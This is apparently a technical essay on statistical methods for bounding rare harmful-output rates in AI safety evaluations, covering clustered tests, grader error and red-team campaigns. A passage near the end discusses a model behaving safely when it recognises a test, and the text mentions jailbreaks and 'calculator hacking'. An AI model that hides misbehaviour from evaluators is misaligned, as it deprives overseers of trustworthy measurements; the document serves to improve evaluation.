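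A confidence bound doesn't require a rival hypothesis, while a likelihood ratio compares only two specified rates. After 299 clean prompts, an evaluator can claim at 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. This claim is consistent with a substantial probability that the rate is 1%. The result is only 4.5 times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%, so someone who began with even odds between those two rates should still assign an 18% probability to the 1% rate.

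Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that produces one harmful output. In a test of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate, the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). Both results favour the lower rate, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a discovered failure. With 520 prompts, a 1% rate would produce 5.2 harmful outputs on average and a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6, so a single one fits the lower rate better. Kaur acknowledges that one harmful output is evidence for the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

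The factor should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, the clean run has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the lower rate is half the higher one, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur then checks whether eight public evaluation suites, most with between 250 and 2,100 prompts, are large enough to detect assumed harm rates. If a model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the probability of seeing none below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At a rate of 0.1%, none of the suites is large enough. A model with that rate would produce no harmful outputs on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time, and none on the largest suite 12% of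 the time.

Comparing two models takes more test cases than bounding the success rate of one. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model. With the eight suites, the probability of detecting that drop ranges from 15% to 59%.

The audit covers only sample size. The harm rates are assumptions, and the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Regardless of these details, benchmarks of this size can provide some evidence about harms at a 1% rate but very little about harms at 0.01%.

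Evaluators can also get stronger evidence by using a skilled red team instead of adding more prompts. If the team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a failed campaign is 9 times as likely if the model is safe. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide evidence this strong at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would break the safe model 85% of the time, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe. These success rates are invented for illustration. Measuring the rate for unsafe models would take a reference model known to be unsafe, and the rate for safe models is even harder to estimate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tries, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

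### When the rate is too small to count

Developers with real traffic can use direct counting to test for quite low rates of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and they set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. By the rule of three, excluding a rate that low takes about 100,000 cases with no misbehaviour.

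At such rates, other errors can be much larger than the sampling error. Williams and colleagues predicted that one known misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4, but the rate measured after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

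An evaluator can sometimes keep the exact guarantee with fewer test cases by first ruling out failures on some inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers an ordinary program that must fail at most once in a billion runs. Testing alone would take about three billion clean runs. If a proof shows that the program can't fail on 99% of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, failures can come only from the remaining 1%. A failure rate of one in ten million is low enough there, so 30 million clean runs on those inputs suffice. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a language model, but a fixed filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model could serve the same purpose.

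For tasks with several steps, an evaluator can test the steps separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses evaluations that start an AI agent from a prepared state at each milestone of a dangerous task. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures give an upper bound of about 0.006% on the probability of passing all four in a row, because the four small probabilities multiply. Getting the same bound by running the whole task would take about 61,000 attempts, all of them failures.

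The implications for deployment depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the 40 results imply that its probability of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, this holds for at most 10 attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened so far. This can't be checked with the test. Suppose some lasting circumstance lets the agent pass every milestone in 9% of deployments, and it passes none in the rest. A fresh test of any milestone would show a success rate of 9%. Multiplying the rates for four milestones gives a chance of less than one in 10,000 of completing the whole task, but the agent would complete it in 9% of deployments.

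### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question many times.

Testing one answer per request can miss this risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

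Their method works as follows:

1. Build a less safe version of the model. The researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, and partly remove it.
2. Bring this version closer to the original, either by blending the two models' word probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few words. A search over a subset of the requests picks the settings.
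3. Draw answers from the less safe model and have another model judge which are harmful.
4. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. Harmless answers get zero. The average over all answers estimates the original model's harmful rate.

Suppose 30% of the less safe model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 3,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimated rate for the original model is then 0.3/3,000, or 0.01%. Sampling directly from the original model would produce only about one harmful answer in 10,000.

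Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and they estimated probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator usually can't apply it to a closed model.

The exact bound's guarantee does not apply here, because the data are no longer successes and failures with one fixed probability. The estimate relies instead on the assumption that the less safe model produces every important kind of harmful answer the original can produce, and often enough for a sample to include it. Blending the models makes every such answer possible, but a test of 500 samples will almost certainly miss a kind that appears once in a million. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the 500 samples will show it. The judge's mistakes also add error.

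The lowest estimates also can't be checked by counting harmful answers. One estimate for the model Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 samples without a harmful answer can only exclude rates above 0.03%. The researchers' main comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so it provides little evidence of accuracy at the rates where the savings would be greatest.

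Angell and colleagues also found that the wording of a request can matter more than sampling error. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the request behind that estimate, the riskiest had an estimated rate of 0.15%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave when users word the same request differently.

### Sampling where failures concentrate

Importance sampling can also change the prompts instead of the model. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this to school mathematics templates with slots for names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few slot values. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

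Their procedure starts by filling the slots uniformly at random and recording which problems the model gets wrong. It then makes the slot values in those problems more likely, draws a new batch and repeats, for ten rounds in all. It draws the final batch from a mixture of the learned distribution and some of the original one, and weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture.

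In the best case, Kim and colleagues' method reduced the number of model runs needed for an interval of the same width by a factor of 156 compared with uniform sampling. Most other reductions were by factors of about 1 to 17, and some templates showed no gain. The method helps when failures concentrate on a few inputs. It also needs some failures to work from, so it offers little to an evaluator whose tests produce none. When a million runs produced no failures, the researchers used the exact bound instead and reported an upper limit of 0.00053%.

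Their intervals for the weighted estimates use the normal approximation. They checked how often the 99% intervals contained a reference value computed from a billion resampled results, and reported savings only for settings where this happened about 99% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings this way.

A guarantee is possible here if the final mixture includes some of the original distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so the weighted results are scores between 0 and 10, and Gaffke's bound for graded scores applies to a fresh, independent batch. If that batch has no failures, however, the bound is ten times as high as the exact bound from the same number of ordinary tests.

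In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behaviours occur by working in stages, using only the model's replies. They score each reply for severity, for instance by length when the concern is runaway output. They keep the prompts that produced the most severe replies, generate variations whose replies are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, four stages reach a rate of one in 10,000. In some cases 200 model runs were enough for an estimate.

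This works only for behaviour that comes in degrees, and because the variations depend on one another, the binomial guarantee again does not hold. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, created by turning random numbers into strings of words. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using their rates to compare models, not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

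The last approach forecasts events that never occurred in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with 100 to 1,000 test queries and measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each one. They put these probabilities on a doubly logarithmic scale and look at how quickly the share of queries above a given risk level falls as that level rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the far end of this curve is often close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to estimate the highest risk among, say, 90,000 queries.

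This worst-query risk differs from the average rate p that a binomial bound limits. A model can be very safe on average and still answer one query harmfully most of the time, and an attacker wants to find that query.

In tests with 10,000 to 90,000 simulated deployment queries, forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the others must have missed by much more. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given risk were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, which is respectable for behaviour that had not appeared in the test.

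The worst-query forecast was too low 34% of the time, so it is a best guess rather than a safe limit. It saves many queries, since Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, but evaluators still have to determine the risk of each test query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires repeated sampling or a method like that of Angell and colleagues.

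Instead of having an exact guarantee, this method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the riskiest query in the test and that the deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The experiments varied only the number of queries, and the researchers point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

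## What if the test cases are not independent draws from the situations that matter?

An exact bound applies to the success rate of the process that generated the test cases. If an evaluator draws 1,000 situations independently from deployment and sees no successes, the 95% upper bound on the deployment rate is 0.30%. If the 1,000 results come from 100 situations run ten times each, the bound is about ten times as high. If deployment differs from the test in an unknown way, the results may give no bound on the deployment rate.

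### Which rate does the bound limit?

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an attack prompt may work on one run and fail on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own success rate. An evaluator may want to bound that rate, the average rate over a fixed list of prompts, or the average over a wider population, such as everything users will ask next month. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) distinguishes fixed benchmarks from randomly drawn tasks because repeated runs give different information about each.

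The tests below all contain 1,000 runs and no successes:

| Test | What the 95% bound limits | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of one prompt | The rate on that prompt | 0.30% |
| 10 runs of each of 100 listed prompts | The average rate on the list | 0.30% |
| 10 runs of each of 100 scenarios drawn at random | The average rate in the population | 2.95% |
| 1 run of each of 1,000 scenarios drawn at random | The average rate in the population | 0.30% |

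A bound on the average success rate only loosely limits the rate for any single prompt. If the average over 100 prompts is 0.30%, one of them could work 30% of the time while the others never work.

The rate also depends on the test's settings. Singh and Singh point out that changing the length limit, answer parser or scorer changes the quantity being measured. A model that starts to give dangerous detail only after 2,000 words will look safe in a test that cuts answers off at 500, and the bound from that test won't apply to users who get the full answer.

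### A fixed list of unequal prompts

A fixed list of prompts violates the binomial assumption of one constant success rate, since one prompt may never work and another may work 40% of the time. The exact bound still holds for the list's average rate if the runs are independent.

The simplest case is a clean result, meaning no successes. If the prompts have success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ with average p̄, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A geometric mean is never greater than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so this product is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ. Unequal rates can therefore only make a clean result less likely, so the bound falls below p̄ no more often than it would with equal rates.

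The general result comes from Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. As Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, state it, the probability of k or fewer successes is never higher with unequal rates than with equal ones, as long as k is at most np̄ − 1. Unequal rates make the count less variable. Its variance is

np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

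and the second term is zero only when all the rates are equal.

Suppose the average success rate over 100 prompts is 8%. The exact 95% upper bound falls below 8% if there are 3 or fewer successes, which happens in 3.7% of evaluations when every prompt has a rate of 8%. If only some prompts ever work, it happens in 2.8% of evaluations with 40 prompts at 20%, in 1.1% with 16 prompts at 50%, and never with 8 prompts that always work, because the count is then always 8.

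Hoeffding's condition on k also has to hold at every count where the bound misses. It does when the rate is below 1 − 1/n, by an inequality that Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) use for a different purpose in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*. With successes and failures swapped, the inequality is that a binomial count has a probability above ¼ of being at or below its mean. The bound misses only at counts whose lower tail is under 5%, so these counts must be at least one success below the mean. At rates closer to 100%, which no safety claim depends on, the guarantee can fail very slightly. For 100 prompts, the miss probability can reach 5.13%, when 99 prompts always work and one works almost 95% of the time.

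Hoeffding's result also covers sampling with quotas. An evaluator might draw 40 prompts at random from requests about hacking, 30 from requests about weapons and 30 from requests about fraud. The trials are independent, but their success rates differ by category. If the quotas match the categories' shares of the population, the average rate across trials is the population rate, so the exact bound applies to the population and tends to be slightly more cautious than it would be without quotas.

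Some evaluators turn off random sampling so that a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Each prompt's success rate is then either 0 or 100%, so running every test prompt once gives the exact success rate for the test set. The only remaining uncertainty is about prompts outside the test set.

### Drawing from a finite pool

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 logged transcripts of an AI agent at work and can afford to read 300 of them, chosen at random. Each transcript either contains a harmful action or does not. The evaluator never reads the same transcript twice, so every clean one slightly raises the share of harmful ones among those left. The count of harmful transcripts follows the hypergeometric distribution:

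P(x harmful in the sample) = C(D, x) · C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here N is the size of the pool, D the unknown number of harmful transcripts in it and n the number the evaluator reads.

The inversion works as before, except that D is a whole number. Scholz takes the upper bound to be the largest D for which the probability of a count no higher than the observed one is greater than δ. In Python:

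```python
from scipy.stats import hypergeom

def upper_from_pool(k, n, pool, delta=0.05):
    bad = k
    while bad < pool and hypergeom.cdf(k, pool, bad + 1, n) > delta:
        bad += 1
    return bad
```

Scholz gives an example to check against, in which 11 defective items in a sample of 50 from a pool of 2,500 give a bound of 841. Leboeuf and colleagues define a similar inverse, modelled on Langford's, as the smallest D for which the probability is at most δ. That is one more than Scholz's bound, so using their code for this purpose requires subtracting one.

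If all 300 transcripts are clean, the hypergeometric bound is 8 harmful transcripts in the pool, or 0.8%, compared with a binomial bound of 0.99%. After 900 clean transcripts, the hypergeometric bound is one transcript, or 0.1%, and the binomial bound is 0.33%. An evaluator who reads the whole pool knows the exact number of harmful transcripts in it and doesn't need a bound.

Accounting for the finite pool lowers the bound only slightly when the sample is a small part of the pool. Scholz's main example concerns 200 rocket motors for a military space programme, of which engineers would test 12. If all 12 are sound, the 95% bound is 42 defective motors, or 21%, compared with 22% from the binomial formula. If 60 are tested and all are sound, the bounds are 4.0% and 4.9%. The binomial formula is still safe to use for a finite pool, because sampling without replacement makes the count less variable.

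As in the binomial case, two-sided intervals can be improved more than one-sided bounds. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (2021) builds two-sided intervals by testing every possible number of successes in the pool, and proves that they are as small as possible in a defined sense.

The hypergeometric bound applies only to the pool. If the 1,000 transcripts are a sample of what the agent will do next year, the evaluator needs the binomial bound for next year's rate, even after reading every transcript.

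### Ten runs of each scenario

Evaluators often run each scenario several times because writing a new one takes far more work than another run. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 scenarios at random from a large population, runs each ten times and sees no successes. Treating the results as 1,000 independent cases gives an upper bound of 0.30%.

Now suppose that the attack always works in 3% of the population's scenarios and never works in the rest. All ten runs of a scenario then give the same result, so the nine repeats add no information. The probability that 100 random scenarios include no vulnerable ones is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. When that happens, the evaluator would report a bound of 0.30%, although the true rate is ten times as high.

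The bound misses more often at lower rates. If the attack always works in 0.5% of scenarios, 61% of evaluations include no vulnerable scenario and give a bound of 0.30%, which is too low, so a bound that should miss at most 5% of the time misses 61% of the time. The bound that holds for any mix of scenarios is 2.95%, the same as for 100 single runs.

When some runs succeed, the simplest valid fix is to count each scenario once, as a success if any of its runs succeeded. The scenarios are independent draws, so the exact bound applies to the probability that a random scenario produces at least one success in ten runs. That probability is at least as high as the average success rate per run, so the bound also holds for that rate.

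This repair can be very conservative. If three of 100 scenarios each have one success in ten runs and the rest have none, it counts those three as full successes and gives a bound of 7.6%. Gaffke's bound for graded scores gives 3.3%. Each scenario's score is the share of its runs that succeeded, here 0.1 for three scenarios and zero for 97, and the bound applies to the mean score. This method also assumes that the scenarios are independent, and its bound is never higher than the one from counting scenarios, because no scenario gets a higher score than it did there. Treating the runs as 1,000 independent cases would give 0.77%, but that figure is not guaranteed to be a valid bound.

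Counting scenarios also makes it possible to bound the risk from persistent attackers. Singh and Singh apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of scenarios with no success, then extend the bound to more attempts. If a random scenario withstands m attempts with probability at least a, it withstands a larger number t with probability at least a^(t/m). In the example, a scenario withstands ten attempts with probability at least 97.05%, at 95% confidence, so it withstands 100 with probability at least 0.9705¹⁰, or 74%. The extension assumes that attempts on the same scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed.

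To learn about 100 attempts without this loss, the evaluator would have to make 100 attempts per scenario. Singh and Singh describe extra tasks and extra runs as serving different purposes, so neither can replace the other. Extra tasks make the estimated distribution of counts more precise, while extra runs allow direct estimates for attackers who try more often.

### Adjusting for correlation

The always-or-never population is the worst case. The outcomes of repeated runs of one scenario are usually correlated but not identical, and an evaluator who knows how strongly they are correlated can claim a tighter bound. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if all scenarios have the same success rate and 1 if each scenario always succeeds or always fails.

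The number of successes in m runs of one scenario has variance

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

because each of the m runs contributes p(1 − p), and each run is also correlated with the m − 1 others. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives an effective number of independent cases, which the evaluator can put into the exact formula. For 100 scenarios with ten runs each and no successes:

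| ρ | Design effect | Effective cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.95% |

This adjustment matches variances, which do not determine how likely a low count is. When there are no successes, though, the adjusted bound is safe to a close approximation if the success rate is low and ρ is correct. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of at least one success in m runs is at least the squared mean of the count divided by the mean of its square. At low rates this is about mp divided by the design effect, which is what the adjustment assumes. When there are one or more successes, the adjusted bound is only an approximation.

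The hard part is estimating ρ. A clean evaluation contains no information about it, because 1,000 identical outcomes have no variance to divide between scenarios and runs. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends for related questions has the same problem, because it is zero when there are no successes. The evaluator has to get ρ from other data, and if there are none, the safe choice is 1.

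Besides their experiment with independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated benchmarks with clustered ones. They drew an overall success rate θ between 0 and 1, then drew a rate for each task from a beta distribution centred on θ. A random parameter d controlled how far the tasks' rates spread, with d = 1 giving ρ = 0.5. Normal intervals fell short of their stated coverage in small samples, with or without clustered standard errors. The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals also fell short of theirs, because they treated the questions as independent. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

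The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because it used the same prior distributions that had generated the data, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that its coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals, though that is a low standard. After a clean evaluation, the upper bound depends heavily on the prior for d, since the data barely constrain d. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method suited to clustered data. Gaffke's bound on the scenario scores now provides one for equal-sized clusters drawn at random.

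### Planning the number of sources

Clusters also arise without repeated runs. A thousand attack prompts may all be variants of 20 jailbreak templates. If the templates are a random sample of those that attackers use and none of the prompts succeeds, the valid upper bound is 13.9%, calculated from 20 cases.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost of such concentration on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates school mathematics problems from templates. One small model answered every problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much the scores varied, and how often ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool:

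| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals had almost the same width in every row because their formula does not account for the source of each problem. With ρ at about 0.74, a second problem from the same template adds little information. Going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

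SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, has much weaker clustering (ρ of about 0.04). Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Qiu mainly asked whether an evaluator can predict these losses before running the test. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated ρ from 15 questions and predicted that the 10 × 10 design would have 3.49 times the standard deviation of the 100 × 1 design. On other questions the ratio was 3.52. For SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems predicted the ratio for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The textbook design effect alone gave 2.77 instead of 3.49, because the 100 × 1 tests included a large share of the available templates and so varied less than independent draws would.

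The data from a concentrated test can't be used to correct its own interval. Resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, since a single repository contains no evidence of how repositories differ. Widening the interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated designs. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct, this correction gave only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with 10. It may also fail in safety evaluations that count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works.

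These results do not establish ρ for rare harms. Qiu's systems solved a substantial share of the problems, and ρ varied about tenfold among systems on the same SWE-bench tasks. A rare attack might succeed only in a few vulnerable scenarios, which would make ρ high even if the model's ordinary errors were spread across many scenarios.

The choice of groups matters too. Qiu sorted the problems of another benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, and the design effect fitted well even though the problems had no common sources. Scores varied because each test contained a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels, and fixing the mix in advance removed this variation. An evaluator should first fix the quotas for known categories of harm, then look for sources that still vary within them, such as templates, authors or simulated environments.

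### Harmful outputs that the grader misses

The bounds so far assume that the evaluator recognises every success. In large evaluations the grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Let s be its detection rate, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the grader flags a share

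r = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If the grader raises no false alarms, the rate of flagged outputs r equals s · p, where s is the fraction of harmful outputs the grader detects and p is the true rate of harmful outputs. Dividing an upper bound on r by s therefore gives an upper bound on p. Suppose the grader detects 80% of harmful outputs and flags none of 100 outputs. The upper bound on r is 2.95%, so the upper bound on p is 2.95% / 0.8, or about 3.7%.

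False alarms can't make this bound too low, because they only raise r. But a few of them can raise a lower bound enough to create the appearance of a danger, so an evaluator who wants to show that a harm occurs should have people check the flagged outputs.

The detection rate is itself an estimate. To measure it, the evaluator can give the grader a set of outputs that people have already judged harmful and count how many it flags. The exact method then gives a lower bound on s. If the upper bound on r has error probability δ₁ and the lower bound on s has error probability δ₂, then

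p ≤ (upper bound on r) / (lower bound on s)

with confidence at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, since the result can be wrong only if one of the two bounds is.

Suppose the grader flagged 80 of 100 known harmful outputs, and then none of 100 test outputs. Splitting a total error probability of 5% equally between the flag rate r and the grader's sensitivity s gives an upper bound on p of 3.62% / 0.708, or 5.1%. Most of the uncertainty about p comes from the test itself, so giving r a larger share lowers the bound. With 4% for r and 1% for s, it is 4.6%. With the same split, it would be 4.1% if the grader had flagged 800 of 1,000 known harmful outputs. The evaluator must choose the split before seeing the results.

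A grader with known flaws can give a much lower upper bound than a small amount of perfect grading, because it can check more outputs. If people read 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.99%. If the grader that flagged 800 of 1,000 harmful examples checks 10,000 outputs and flags none, the bound is 0.04%.

That lower figure is valid only if the known harmful outputs resemble the ones the tested model would produce. A grader may catch 80% of blatant examples and only 20% of subtle ones. If the tested model's harmful outputs are all subtle, the correct divisor is 0.2, however large the validation set is.

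Adding a second grader helps only if it catches harmful outputs that the first one misses. Two graders that each detect 80% of harmful outputs would together detect 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same ones. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, 2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association between their failures. The agents were carrying out tasks rather than grading outputs, so the 90% figure does not apply directly to graders, but it is a good reason to validate a pair of graders together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

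### Differences that more test cases cannot remove

A bound from a test carries over to deployment only if the test inputs and deployment inputs are related in a known way. Suppose no kind of input is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, and the model responds to each input the same way in both. The success rate in deployment is then at most five times the rate in the test, so a bound of 2.95% becomes 14.8%.

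Inputs that the test could never have included are a bigger problem, because the model might fail on all of them. If they make up 1% of deployment traffic, the bound on the overall rate is 0.99 × 2.95% + 1%, or 3.9%. A test with a million cases and no failures would shrink the first term almost to zero but leave the 1% unchanged. Public prompt lists create a related problem if the developer has trained the model on them, because the model may then refuse the listed prompts but comply with similar ones.

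Williams and colleagues used a deployment simulation in 2026 to predict how often "calculator hacking" would occur, and it was about 21 times as common after release as they had predicted. An exact bound would not have prevented the mistake. For example, if 2 of 100,000 simulated replies had shown the behavior, the 95% upper bound would have been 6.3 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the 35.2 per 100,000 measured after release.

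Attackers choose their inputs, so the average success rate can be the wrong quantity to measure even if the test cases were a perfect sample. If 100 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.95%. At that rate, someone who makes another 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker also learns from each reply and reuses whatever works, so a single reliable prompt can matter more than the average.

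The evaluator can approximate this threat more closely by treating a whole red-team campaign as one test case. If 20 independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the probability that such a campaign succeeds is 13.9%. This bound applies to teams with the same skills, budget and knowledge as those tested. A new jailbreak technique published the following week would change the success rate by an amount that the evaluator could not have predicted from the 20 results.

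A model that behaves more safely when it recognises a test lowers the measured rate of unsafe behaviour, by the same arithmetic as a grader that misses failures. Suppose the model recognises 90% of test cases and always behaves safely in them, but behaves as it would in deployment in the other 10%. The test rate is then a tenth of the deployment rate, so an upper bound of 2.95% on the test rate means an upper bound of 29.5% on the deployment rate. If the model recognises every test case, the evaluator will see no unsafe behaviour, whatever the sample size or the deployment rate.

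An evaluator can measure a grader's detection rate with known harmful outputs. Measuring how often a model hides its behaviour is harder, because it requires examples of what the same model does when it believes that nobody is testing it. Asking the model whether it thinks a scenario is a test gives some evidence, but a model that hides its behaviour could also hide its suspicions. Using real conversations as test inputs should make the model less likely to recognise a test, though the evaluator cannot measure how much less likely by running more of them.

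## What if evaluators stop early, run many tests or pick the best model?

The exact bound can fail far more than 5% of the time if the evaluator uses the results to choose which model to report or when to stop. Langford requires the learner to commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples. Suppose a developer finds 3 working jailbreaks in 100 attempts, trains the model to resist those 3 and runs the same 100 prompts again. All 100 now fail, but the 2.95% upper bound for 0 successes in 100 attempts is not valid for the new model, because the developer used the test prompts to build it.

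Picking the best of several models causes the same problem, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose ten versions of a model each have a true success rate of 3%. A developer tests each version on its own 100 cases and reports the one with the fewest successes. A single version has no successes with probability 4.8%, so at least one of the ten has none with probability 1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰, or 39%. In that case, the developer reports an upper bound of 2.95%, which is below the true rate. Each of the ten bounds is valid on its own, but the one the developer picks is too low 39% of the time. With fifty versions, the picked bound would be too low 91% of the time.

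### Splitting the error probability

The standard repair uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If an evaluator calculates m exact bounds, each with error probability δ/m, all m bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so it doesn't matter which one the evaluator reports. The tests don't have to be independent, so the evaluator can test all the versions on the same prompts.

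Suppose an evaluator tests 20 categories of harm with 100 cases each and sees no successes. Splitting a 5% error probability equally among the categories leaves 0.25% for each, which raises each bound from 2.95% to 5.8%. With no successes in n cases, the bound is roughly ln(m/δ)/n for m claims and a total error probability of δ, so it grows slowly with the number of claims. It doubles when the number of claims rises from one to 20, and doubles again only at 8,000. The evaluator would need 200 cases per category, still with no successes, to bring each of the 20 bounds back to 2.95%.

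Some claims about many categories need no split. Suppose a policy allows release only if all 20 rates are below 3%, and the evaluator will claim this only if all 20 tests are clean. If the claim is false, at least one category has a true rate of 3% or more. With 100 cases per category, that category's test is clean with probability 4.8% or less, so 100 cases are enough. The split is necessary if the evaluator will publish a bound for every category whatever the results, or will single out the categories that did well. The evaluator has to choose between these plans before the test.

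Langford's Occam's Razor bound allows an unequal split. Give each system c that might be reported a weight P(c), with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every c at once:

true rate of c ≤ the exact bound for c with error probability δ · P(c)

The test set bound implies that the bound for c misses with probability at most δ · P(c). The union bound then implies that the probability that any of the bounds misses is at most the sum of these terms, which is δ.

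Langford's slides give an example with 2 errors in 100 cases and a two-sided interval with a total error probability of 10%. The upper limit is 6.2% for a classifier tested alone and 8.9% for one with a weight of 0.1. In the example with 20 harm categories, an evaluator who is most worried about one category could give it half the total weight. That category's bound after 100 clean cases would fall from 5.8% to 3.6%, and the bounds for the other 19 would rise to 6.4%.

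The evaluator must fix the weights before seeing the data. Giving all the weight to the best-scoring model afterwards brings back the ordinary bound and its 39% failure rate. Langford calls the weights a "prior", in quotation marks, because the guarantee holds whether or not they describe anyone's beliefs. A poor choice of weights only makes the bounds that matter higher than necessary.

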